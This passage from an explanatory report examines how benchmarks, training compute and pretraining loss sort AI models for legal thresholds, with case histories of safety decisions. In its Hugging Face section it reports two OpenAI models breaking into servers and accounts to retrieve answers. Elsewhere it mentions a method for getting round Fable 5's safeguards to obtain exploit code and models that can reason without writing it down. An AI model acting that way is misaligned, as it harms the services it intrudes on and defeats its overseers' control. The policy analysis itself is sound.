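Writing a new test is expensive, so people look for cheaper ways to detect contamination. Developers can search their own training data for long strings of words that match the test, but outsiders rarely have access to that data. Outsiders can sometimes measure how much probability a model assigns to the exact text of the questions, which tends to be higher for text the model has seen before. Zhang and colleagues found that this measure was only loosely related to how much a model's score dropped on new problems (a rank correlation of 0.36). Of all the models they tested, one version of Mixtral 8x22B assigned the test text the lowest probability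 and another assigned it the highest, yet their scores dropped by similar amounts.

It is also suspicious when a model's answer matches an answer key that is wrong. Gema and colleagues noticed that in law and formal logic, models matched the key about as often on faulty questions as on sound ones, and suggested memorisation as the reason. The evidence is stronger for logic than for law, because many of the law questions were faulty in not saying which country's law applied, and a model could guess that it was American.

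OpenAI tested whether models could recite the answers to SWE-bench Verified. It had GPT-5 question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for 15 turns per problem, varying its approach. A second model checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away. All three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks. When given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash produced the exact code change.

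Reciting an answer proves that a model was trained on it, but doesn't show how much that raised its score. The best clue to the size of the effect is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems, worth 6.2 points, that OpenAI had judged almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. While working on one, the model recalled that a later version of the software had introduced a setting that the tests required but the description didn't mention.

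On this benchmark, contamination raises scores and faulty tests lower them. Suppose a model solves 400 of the 500 problems, or 80%, and 31 of those are flawed problems that it solved with help from memory. It has then solved 369 of the 418 sound problems, or 88%. Its score would be eight points too low, unless it had also memorised many fixes to the sound problems. Correcting only for contamination would lower the score further and make it less accurate.

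OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, eighteen months after publishing the benchmark, and now recommends SWE-bench Pro instead. Questioning models in the same way about SWE-bench Pro revealed some contamination, but less, and no model could recite a complete fix. A law that named SWE-bench Verified in 2024 would now depend on a test that its publisher no longer trusts.

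Models that can search the web can find the answers during the test. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview on Humanity's Last Exam, it blocked sites known to discuss the questions, had another model read every transcript, and marked an answer wrong if Mythos Preview had looked it up.

### Choosing which results to publish

A developer can get a misleading score from a sound test by running it many times and publishing the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documents this on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote for the better of two unnamed models' answers. The site let a few favoured companies test several versions of a model in private and publish only the score they chose. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most. In the paper's simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. On the Arena's scale, a model with a 100-point lead should win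 about 64% of its comparisons.

Some of that gain may be real, because the best of ten different versions may be better than the average one. But *The Leaderboard Illusion* also tested the effect on the live site and found that submitting several versions could raise the best score even when the models were identical.

The same thing can happen on an ordinary benchmark. Suppose a developer tests ten equally good versions of a model, and chance moves each score independently by about 3.2 points. On average, the highest score will be about five points too high and the lowest about five points too low.

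Developers competing for customers have a reason to publish their highest score. If a high score brings legal duties, they may prefer to publish their lowest, so selective reporting that now causes false positives could cause false negatives under a threshold.

### When testers get too little out of a model

Scores can also be too low because testers elicited the model's abilities poorly. Zhang and colleagues found an example by accident. DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL, a small model specialised in mathematics, scored 18.7% on GSM8k with their standard prompt. The same model scored 76.0% on the same questions with an alternative prompt, which used different worked examples and a different way of stating the answer. The automatic grader was probably rejecting correct answers in an unexpected format, which the researchers knew could happen.

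A rule with a 50% threshold would have missed this model because of the wording of the standard prompt. That poor prompt also hid signs of contamination. With it, the model scored three points higher on the new problems than on the old ones, but with the alternative prompt it scored six points lower on the new problems.

A gap of 57 points is exceptional. Between the two prompts, the score changed by less than one point for GPT-4, five points for GPT-4 Turbo and nine points for one version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. The differences can be much larger when a task needs tools and many steps. For example, Pimpale and colleagues' two forecasts for SWE-bench Verified differ by 33 points.

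Safety measures, like poor elicitation, can lower a model's score below its actual capability. Claude Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5 but has extra safeguards against dangerous requests. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the model refused 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, and that its standing fell significantly where testers counted refusals as failures. Artificial Analysis (2026) used a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, when the safeguards intervened, which happened in about 8% of its tasks, mostly on scientific questions.

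The safeguards are most likely to intervene on the subjects that a capability threshold covers, such as biology and cybersecurity, so testing the public version would tend to understate the underlying model's ability in those subjects. Testing the public version would also mean implicitly accepting the argument about safeguards that the European Commission rejects.

### Sampling error

A test contains only some of the questions that its makers could have asked, so a model's score depends partly on luck. If the model would get a share p of all such questions right, and the test contains n of them, the standard error of its score is

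√(p × (1 − p) / n)

If a model with a true level of 70% takes a 200-question test, the standard error of its score is 3.2 points. It would score between 64% and 76% on about 95% of such tests. If a rule covers models that score at least 70%, a model with a true level of 66% has about a one-in-eight chance of being a false positive.

Halving the error takes four times as many questions, and reducing it to one point at this level would take 2,100 questions. That is feasible for multiple-choice questions but very expensive for long, realistic tasks, such as those METR has too few of. Repeating the same test averages out the variation in a model's answers but not the error that comes from which questions happen to be on the test.

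The formula assumes that the questions are independent. The 544 prompts in Humanity's First Exam come in 136 families of four. If a model tended to pass or fail a whole family together, the test would be only about as precise as one with 136 independent questions, and the true standard error would be up to twice what the formula gives.

The table summarises how each fault affects a rule that covers models scoring above a set level.

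| Fault | Effect on the score | Typical size | Resulting misclassification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation | strong models get nearly the same score | nine months of progress may add less than two points | false negatives if the threshold is at or above the ceiling |
| Wrong answer keys or faulty tests | too low | up to 6 points on MMLU as a whole, about 30 on its virology questions, up to 16 on SWE-bench Verified | false negatives |
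| Contamination | too high | 0 to 8 points on GSM8k | false positives |
| Publishing only the best result | too high | about 5 points for the best of ten on a 200-question test | false positives |
| Publishing only the worst result | too low | about 5 points for the worst of ten on a 200-question test | false negatives |
| Weak elicitation | too low | often 1 to 10 points from the prompt alone, 57 in an extreme case | false negatives |
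| Sampling error | too high or too low | about 3 points on a 200-question test | both kinds |

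## How well does training compute sort models by capability, and would pretraining loss do better?

Training compute ranks models fairly well when one company trained them at about the same time and with similar methods. It does much worse across companies and years, because better methods keep reducing the compute that a given ability requires. Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any further training, reflects many of those improvements. But it leaves out whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning afterwards, and a developer can easily make it look worse. Loss would probably work better as an early warning than as a legal threshold.

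### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend a compute threshold as an initial filter on practical grounds. Training compute correlates with capability, because a larger model trained on more data usually predicts text better and does better at most tasks. Developers can estimate compute before training, and outsiders can check it, since a large run keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks and leaves records at the data centre.

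By early 2025, lawmakers were relying on the correlation between training compute and capability. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, pointed out that most frontier-AI rules assumed more capable models would come from scaling up pretraining, even though companies had begun to turn to other methods, such as reasoning. Caputo also cited growing evidence that pretraining might be reaching its limits. The concern about other methods was justified, but the worry about pretraining has not held up, since OpenAI's pretraining improved much faster in 2026 than in the years before.

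*Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) describes models that keep improving when they use more computation on a task than they ever used on one during training. Such a model's training compute stays the same however much computation its user applies to a task, so a single training compute figure can correspond to a wide range of abilities. Tillman expects this to make testing for dangerous capabilities much harder too, so replacing compute with benchmarks would not remove the problem.

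Training compute can also overstate a model's capability. For any compute budget, some balance between model size and amount of data gives the lowest loss. Companies often train a smaller model on far more data than this balance calls for, because a smaller model costs less to run. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, estimate this overtraining at up to a hundredfold for frontier models. Part of such a model's training compute therefore goes toward making it cheaper to run rather than more capable.

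### How fast a fixed threshold drifts

Algorithmic progress changes the relation between compute and capability every year, so a legislator cannot correct for these differences just once. Current estimates of the pace of this progress range from about twofold to tenfold a year.

The low end comes from an experiment by Patel and Han. They took a representative public training recipe and a public data set from each of several years between 2019 and 2025, trained small models with combinations of the two, and compared the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, the improvement in data was equivalent to a 12.0-fold increase in compute, and the improvement in recipes to a 3.7-fold increase. The two gains were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

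A model at the EU's threshold uses a million times as much compute as the ones in this experiment, so the result may not carry over. Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection helps large models less. They also think newer designs helped mainly by making very large training runs possible, which a small experiment can't show.

Vladimir Nesov, who posts estimates of training run sizes on the forum LessWrong, gives a figure in the middle. In a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, Nesov estimates that the pretraining methods that became available in 2026 give about a threefold gain.

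The tenfold figure is a rumour about what AI companies measure internally. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that a company works out how much compute its older methods would have needed to match its new model's performance, then divides that by the compute the new model used. In Davidson's invented example, the new model uses 3 × 10^25 FLOP and the old methods would have needed 10^26, so the gain is about threefold.

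A legal threshold of, say, 10^26 FLOP goes out of date as developers need less compute to reach abilities that once took that much. The runs that now reach those abilities are smaller than a company's newest one, and some methods help less in smaller runs. In Davidson's hypothetical example, a design improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and 4 at 10^25 FLOP. A company's own figure for algorithmic progress may therefore overstate how quickly a threshold goes out of date.

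If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years a fixed threshold is wrong by

t × log10(g) orders of magnitude

The table applies this to a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Error after one year | Compute needed after one year | Compute needed after two years | Time until the error is tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold | 0.27 orders of magnitude | 5.3 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^25 | 3.6 years |
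| 3-fold | 0.48 orders of magnitude | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 years |
| 10-fold | 1 order of magnitude | 10^25 | 10^24 | 1 year |

With a threefold drift each year, a fixed threshold is wrong by about half an order of magnitude after one year. The error exceeds the European Commission's 30% margin for compute estimates after about three months. If 40% of models lay within each order of magnitude near the threshold, as in the earlier examples, the rule would misclassify 19% of models after one year and 38% after two.

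All of these would be false negatives if the rule targets a fixed ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, because more and more models would have that ability while staying below the threshold. The EU's AI Act targets models that match the most advanced ones. For that purpose, a fixed threshold can also become too low, because as developers use more compute, models that are no longer near the frontier cross it.

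### Frontier models below 10^26 FLOP

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, and many with considerably less. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that he thought outsiders overestimated the compute behind Claude. He attributed much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms. As AI does more of the algorithm research, progress could speed up even if training runs grow little.

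Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, went further the same day: according to another Chinese report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP in any single training run, though it would still need a lot of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. California's and New York's laws both set their threshold at 10^26 FLOP.

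When Anthropic supported California's law, it described 10^26 FLOP as a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects this change to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. If so, competitors need more compute to train similar models, so their models are more likely to be above 10^26 already.

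Cutting the American threshold tenfold would offset about two years of drift if the drift is threefold a year, but only one year if it is tenfold. The cut would also make the threshold match the EU's, which Erben and colleagues wanted to raise to 10^26. If the EU had followed their advice, most of the Claude models released in 2026 might not have been presumed to have high-impact capabilities.

The disclosure includes no model names or compute totals. A model that used 9 × 10^25 FLOP and one that used 9 × 10^24 would both fit McCandlish's description, but Anthropic's recommended threshold would cover only the first. According to backslashN, McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning. The EU's total also includes compute used to generate private synthetic data, so a model's EU total could be higher than the figure McCandlish had in mind.

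Nesov thinks the word "most" allows for exceptions among the largest models. On this reading, the Mythos and Fable models used more than 10^26 FLOP, and Opus 5.5 probably did too. Opus 4.5 to 4.8 probably used less, and Opus 5.0 possibly used less too. Nesov had previously estimated about 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the Opus 4 models. The new guess assumes half as many chips and a number format that runs at half the speed, which reduces the total to a quarter, about 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

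If the new guess is right, an informed outsider's earlier estimate was off by 0.6 orders of magnitude and put these models on the wrong side of California's threshold. Erben and colleagues reported that outside estimates agreed to within a factor of two, but this is weaker evidence of accuracy if both methods depend on guesses about the same secret training run.

Under Nesov's reading, California's threshold would still cover Anthropic's most capable models but miss the ones just behind them, including Opus 4.6, which more than doubled the longest time horizon METR had measured when it came out in February 2026. Nesov reasons that if Fable 5 used 3 × 10^26 FLOP, matching it with the newer methods would take only about 10^26, which is right at the threshold. Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next large model to January 2027. Nesov expects that model to use about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, so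 the company's largest models may stay above the threshold for some time.

The disclosure also matters for proposed international agreements that would slow AI development by monitoring large computing clusters. backslashN worries that small, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough to train dangerous models, if they are not already. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require.

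### The incident at Hugging Face

In July 2026, two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. The models were trying to retrieve a set of answers, and they also got into accounts on several other online services before Hugging Face detected the intrusion. A California State Assembly analysis quotes a count of 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state's law did not apply to the incident.

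IT之家 reports that McCandlish blames the compute threshold for this gap. The threshold can explain the Hugging Face case only if both OpenAI models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. McCandlish can't confirm that, and has said that Anthropic does not know other developers' training figures. A law can also miss an incident for reasons unrelated to compute, such as a narrow definition of what developers must report.

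In November California published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report on how to strengthen its AI safety laws. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report's main recommendations are that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing throughout training and deployment, expand incident reporting, and be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. If standards applied to every company, it would matter less which side of a compute threshold a model was on.

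### What pretraining loss measures

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token in a text. To measure its loss, testers take text that the model has not seen and record the probability q that it gives to each token that actually comes next. The loss is the average of −ln q over all N tokens:

loss = −(ln q₁ + ln q₂ + … + ln q_N) / N

A model's loss falls as its predictions improve. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so loss is also called log-perplexity. A model that always gave the correct token a 50% probability would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

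In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that AI developers should use pretraining loss to compare their models and set shared safety standards. He thinks a model's intelligence comes mainly from learning to predict a very large body of data, and that other methods mostly make use of that intelligence. 机器之心 adds that loss sums up broad ability in one number, does not saturate as easily as a benchmark, and is available before reinforcement learning begins. It also argues that a fall in loss can warn of new abilities before anyone has thought to test for them.

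OpenAI measured its models' loss on a held-out sample of its own code. The loss was 0.904 for GPT-4o, 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 0.732 for an unreleased model. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, the typical probability (geometric mean) that these models gave to the correct token was 40%, 47%, and 48%, respectively.

Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" once loss falls to between 0.68 and 0.70, but adds, "I don't know what those capabilities will be" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Pachocki therefore proposes common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone, such as a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

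It is hard to predict when models will reach such a limit, because the trend in loss has changed as abruptly as the trends in benchmark scores. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out the unreleased model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Starting from 0.732, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months at the new rate and almost a year and a half at the old one.

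The size of the speed-up is also uncertain. 机器之心 reports METR's range as roughly four to ten times the earlier rate, which would put the arrival at 0.70 from under two months to more than four. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, in which case extrapolating from even the recent rate may underestimate progress.

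### How well loss ranks models

Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's losses. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but objects to basing a limit on it. The table shows losses alongside scores on Anthropic's capability index. Losses are comparable only within one company.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
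|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Unreleased Claude model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
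| Unreleased Claude model, September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Unreleased Claude model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Suppose a rule is meant to cover models that score at least 140, and regulators set a pretraining loss limit of 0.89 for OpenAI. The rule would cover GPT-4.5, which scores below 140, and miss o1 and o3, which score above it. o1 and o3 gained most of their advantage from reinforcement learning, which happens after developers measure pretraining loss.

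A compute threshold could have led to a similar mistake, because GPT-4.5 was an unusually large model. But the EU and California count the compute used for reinforcement learning, so enough reinforcement learning will eventually push a model over a compute threshold, even though it doesn't change the model's pretraining loss.

Loss does much better on the seven Claude models from Fable 5 onwards. In 20 of their 21 possible pairs, the model with the lower loss has the higher score. The exception is the unreleased model from August, which had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but scored 1.6 points lower. This result may be partly due to timing, since newer models probably benefited from better reinforcement learning as well as better pretraining.

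Small errors in forecasting loss would cause large errors in the predicted score on Anthropic's scale. From Fable 5 to the unreleased model from November, loss fell by 0.025 and the score rose by 16.4 points, or about 6.6 points for each 0.01 of loss. An error of 0.012 in the loss forecast would equal the gap between Fable 5.2 and the November model.

The relation between pretraining loss and capability also changed over OpenAI's history. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. Loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3. According to 机器之心, METR found that improvement in OpenAI's capability scores accelerated much less in 2026 than improvement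 in its loss. A regulator who had estimated the relation from models before GPT-5.3 would have misjudged the capability of later ones.

Even without reinforcement learning, a model with lower loss can give more wrong answers. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that perplexity sometimes ranks a confident model above a more accurate one. On a hypothetical test with two options per question, a model that always gives the right option a 60% probability would answer every question correctly and have a loss of 0.51. A model that always gives its chosen option a 99% probability, but is wrong on one question in ten, would have a loss of only 0.47.

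### The lack of a common scale

The developers of Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra each measure loss on their own test data and in their own units, so outsiders can compare only the shapes of the two loss curves, as Faisal reports from Kaplan's post. Fable 5.2's lower loss (0.237, compared with 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra) therefore doesn't mean that it predicts text better.

Losses are hard to compare across models partly because models divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which makes each token easier to predict. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with −ln q adding up to 1,000 for each. If one divides the passage into 1,250 tokens and the other into 2,000, their average losses per token are 0.80 and 0.50. A rule that covers models with losses below 0.70 would cover only the second model.

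Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this, and people at OpenAI responded that such adjustments are not hard. The test data matters too, since a company's own code may resemble its training data more than a competitor's does. Larsen, Lifland and Westover think a third party could easily make a shared data set (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026). It would have to stay secret, because a model trained on it would predict it unusually well.

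The same problem can affect comparisons between one company's older and newer models. GPT-4o divides text into tokens differently from GPT-4. It generally produces fewer, longer tokens, which are harder to predict, so without a correction it would look worse than it should next to GPT-4. Mowshowitz says the published curve may not correct for this. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, though OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of test data is small.

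### How developers could manipulate loss

A developer that wanted to stay on the permitted side of a loss limit would need to make its model's predictions worse without harming its useful abilities. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that remains very capable but assigns zero probability to every token containing the letter Z, which makes its perplexity infinite. An auditor would notice that at once, but subtler changes would also work. Making 1% of the correct tokens 20 times less likely would raise the model's loss by about 0.03, slightly more than the difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and OpenAI's unreleased model.

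Some changes would be hard to classify as cheating. A company might have legitimate reasons to train its model to predict several tokens at once, even though this could worsen the model's ordinary loss. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan's examples include changing how the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model's parameters) falls towards the end of training. A company could also let its test data differ in format from the model's training data.

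Kaplan argues that incentives make manipulation a bigger problem for loss than for capability scores. Customers don't buy a model for its pretraining loss, so a company gives up almost nothing by making the loss worse. To lower a capability score, it would have to sell a worse product or misreport the results, which auditors could detect more easily. In a discussion of the proposal, Zach Stein-Perlman made a similar point about how easily a developer could raise perplexity. Davidmanheim replied that most other plausible measures are even easier to manipulate, although deliberately worsening the loss on a known data set would be trivial.

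### How a limit on loss could change training

Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. They could pretrain a smaller model that stays within the limit, then do much more reinforcement learning on it. They might also move some ordinary text prediction into that later stage, where the limit does not apply. The rule itself would then weaken the link between pretraining loss and capability.

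Kaplan also thinks this kind of training may be less safe. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and a mistake in how even one rewards the model can encourage bad behaviour. In automated tests of four Claude models that began post-training together, misbehaviour scores fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this result preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 also seemed the most likely to realise it was being tested. Kaplan acknowledges that lower loss carries a risk too, because models with lower loss can do more without writing their reasoning down, which makes them harder to monitor.

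Larsen and colleagues also object that algorithmic progress would continue while the limit was in force. A company could keep discovering better methods without using them in a large training run, then advance very quickly once the limit was lifted or broken. Someone could also steal the methods. Larsen and colleagues would prefer a rule that also restricts research into new algorithms.

They still favour the proposal because they think an incomplete limit can slow progress and developers could amend it as they discovered its flaws. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning alongside tests of the finished model. Part of the disagreement is about how much companies can achieve with reinforcement learning alone. Larsen and colleagues think further post-training may be enough to turn today's pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers. If they are right, a developer could reach one of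 the capabilities that most worry regulators without lowering its pretraining loss.

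## What has happened when someone had to decide whether a model had crossed a capability threshold?

Several times since 2025, AI companies and the US government have had to decide how to treat a model before the evidence was clear. The companies added safeguards, or held a model back, when their tests could not rule out a dangerous ability. The government restricted models without publishing a threshold. Better tests have since given some support to Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos Preview, but most of the other decisions are hard to check even in hindsight.

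### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Until May 2025 it released every model under ASL-2, which involves training the model to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and protecting it against opportunistic theft. ASL-3 is meant to withstand sophisticated non-state attackers. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections*, a model needs ASL-3 if it reaches a capability threshold or if the company has not yet determined that the model is "sufficiently far below" one.

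Claude Opus 4 came under the second condition. Anthropic had concluded that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need ASL-3, but warned that a model in the near future might. When it released Opus 4 in May 2025, it still did not know whether the model had crossed the threshold. The tests had not put the model over the threshold or far enough below it to be sure. Techzim's *Claude Opus 4 Pushes Boundaries* (2025) quotes the company's concern that it could not "clearly rule out" that the model could help people acquire knowledge about such weapons.

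Under this policy, the less precise the tests are, the earlier safeguards begin. If testers can place a model's ability only to within six months of progress either way, a company that wants to be sure its safeguards are in place in time must add them about six months before its best estimate reaches the threshold.

If Opus 4 was a false positive, the burden was considerable. ASL-3 involved more than 100 security controls, along with classifiers, automated systems that check requests and responses for dangerous material. The classifiers used some extra computing power and occasionally blocked legitimate questions. But Anthropic also had a reason to act early even if Opus 4 was not dangerous. It wanted to test and improve the safeguards before a later model needed them. It said it might remove them if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

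### ChatGPT Agent

In July 2025 OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT Agent, a system that can use a computer terminal and draw on a user's own files. A model meets OpenAI's threshold for "High" biological capability if it could "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm". The *ChatGPT agent system card* acknowledges that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the system could do this, but OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution and turned on the associated safeguards.

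The scores alone do not explain the decision. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that ChatGPT Agent scored about as well as earlier models such as o3 on OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities. It adds that this was the first time OpenAI had based its argument for a system's safety on safeguards and not just on a lack of dangerous abilities. If the scores measured the target capability well, OpenAI should have treated o3 and ChatGPT Agent alike, so either o3 was a false negative or ChatGPT Agent was a false positive. Alternatively, the agent's tools may have made it more dangerous in ways the tests missed.

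OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card used almost the same words to classify the company's next major model as High, still without definitive evidence. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological risks, praised the ChatGPT Agent decision as an example for other developers.

Active Site's laboratory trial of models from mid-2025 is the closest thing to a later check on these two decisions. Novices with AI did no better than those with only the internet, which is weak evidence that the High label was a false positive. If AI had doubled the true completion rate from the internet-only group's 6.6% to about 13%, a trial of this size would have shown a statistically clear difference less than a third of the time. The trial also did not test other ways of helping an attacker, such as planning or obtaining materials. In addition, o3 had already matched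 the best team of virologists on a written test, which is evidence against a false positive.

A larger trial could give a clearer answer, but the companies have little reason to pay for one. Both have since released much stronger models, so it no longer matters much in practice whether Opus 4 or ChatGPT Agent had crossed the threshold.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. It gave the model to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing to find and fix flaws in their own software. Anthropic justified the limited release by describing a "leap" in the model's ability to find and exploit flaws. This justification compares the model with earlier ones but does not specify a level of ability at which a company should hold a model back.

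In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the UK government's AI Security Institute also reports a clear advance, with continued improvement on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text, and significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. The tests could not establish whether the model could attack well-defended systems, as Quinn pointed out on the technology site Digit. Whether it could was probably the most important question for anyone deciding whether to release the model.

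Two months later, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence. It combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model exploits flaws, into one index, using a version of the method behind Epoch's general capabilities index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

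People disagreed about the size of the jump to Mythos Preview partly because they were discussing different versions of the model. An early version was very close to GPT-5.5, while the one Glasswing partners received in April was much stronger. Several of the first tests were also nearly saturated, which hid the difference until harder benchmarks came out. A developer that tested only the early version on those benchmarks could have concluded that the model was nothing special.

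The evidence about finding flaws is less clear. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded was 2.4 times the 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models, so some of the increase may have come from people searching harder. Nobody outside these organisations knows how much more they spent, so the gain per dollar is unknown.

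Reports from individual users also differ. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated Mythos Preview as equal to elite security researchers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already searched for flaws, got one minor vulnerability and four false alarms from the model. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's main advantages in this area were probably fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws mattered.

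This mixed result is weaker evidence against the restriction than it might seem, because an attacker has to find a flaw and then exploit it. If earlier models were already good at finding flaws, attackers were limited by their ability to exploit them, which is where Mythos Preview improved most.

Critics of the restriction pointed out that OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 without a wave of disastrous attacks. That release is the closest thing to a natural experiment, but GPT-5.5 was weaker than the April version of Mythos Preview at the specific skill that worried Anthropic.

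A model seven months ahead of a trend may also still be well short of a dangerous threshold, and one exactly on trend may be the first to cross it. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, argued that Mythos Preview was roughly on trend given its size and the time that had passed, but had still reached a frightening level of ability.

### The federal decisions of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on the security of advanced AI. It gave a group of agencies led by the National Security Agency (NSA) 60 days to develop a classified way of testing models' cyber abilities and to set a threshold for a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director would make the final decision about each model, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). The government made its first major decisions before the 60 days were up.

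Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, ordered the company not to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities, so it shut off both models for everyone. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, called the order the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

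Reuters saw a copy of Lutnick's letter and reported on it in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, published by the Miami Herald. The letter's stated reason was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. That risk depends on who can get access and how well the safeguards work, as well as on what the models can do. No published account of the letter mentions a benchmark score, a compute total or any other measure that would separate these two models from their competitors.

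Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company had received only verbal evidence of a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had used this method to make the model identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same code. If that is right, the finding was no reason to single out Fable 5. But Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, and the government has not published its own evidence.

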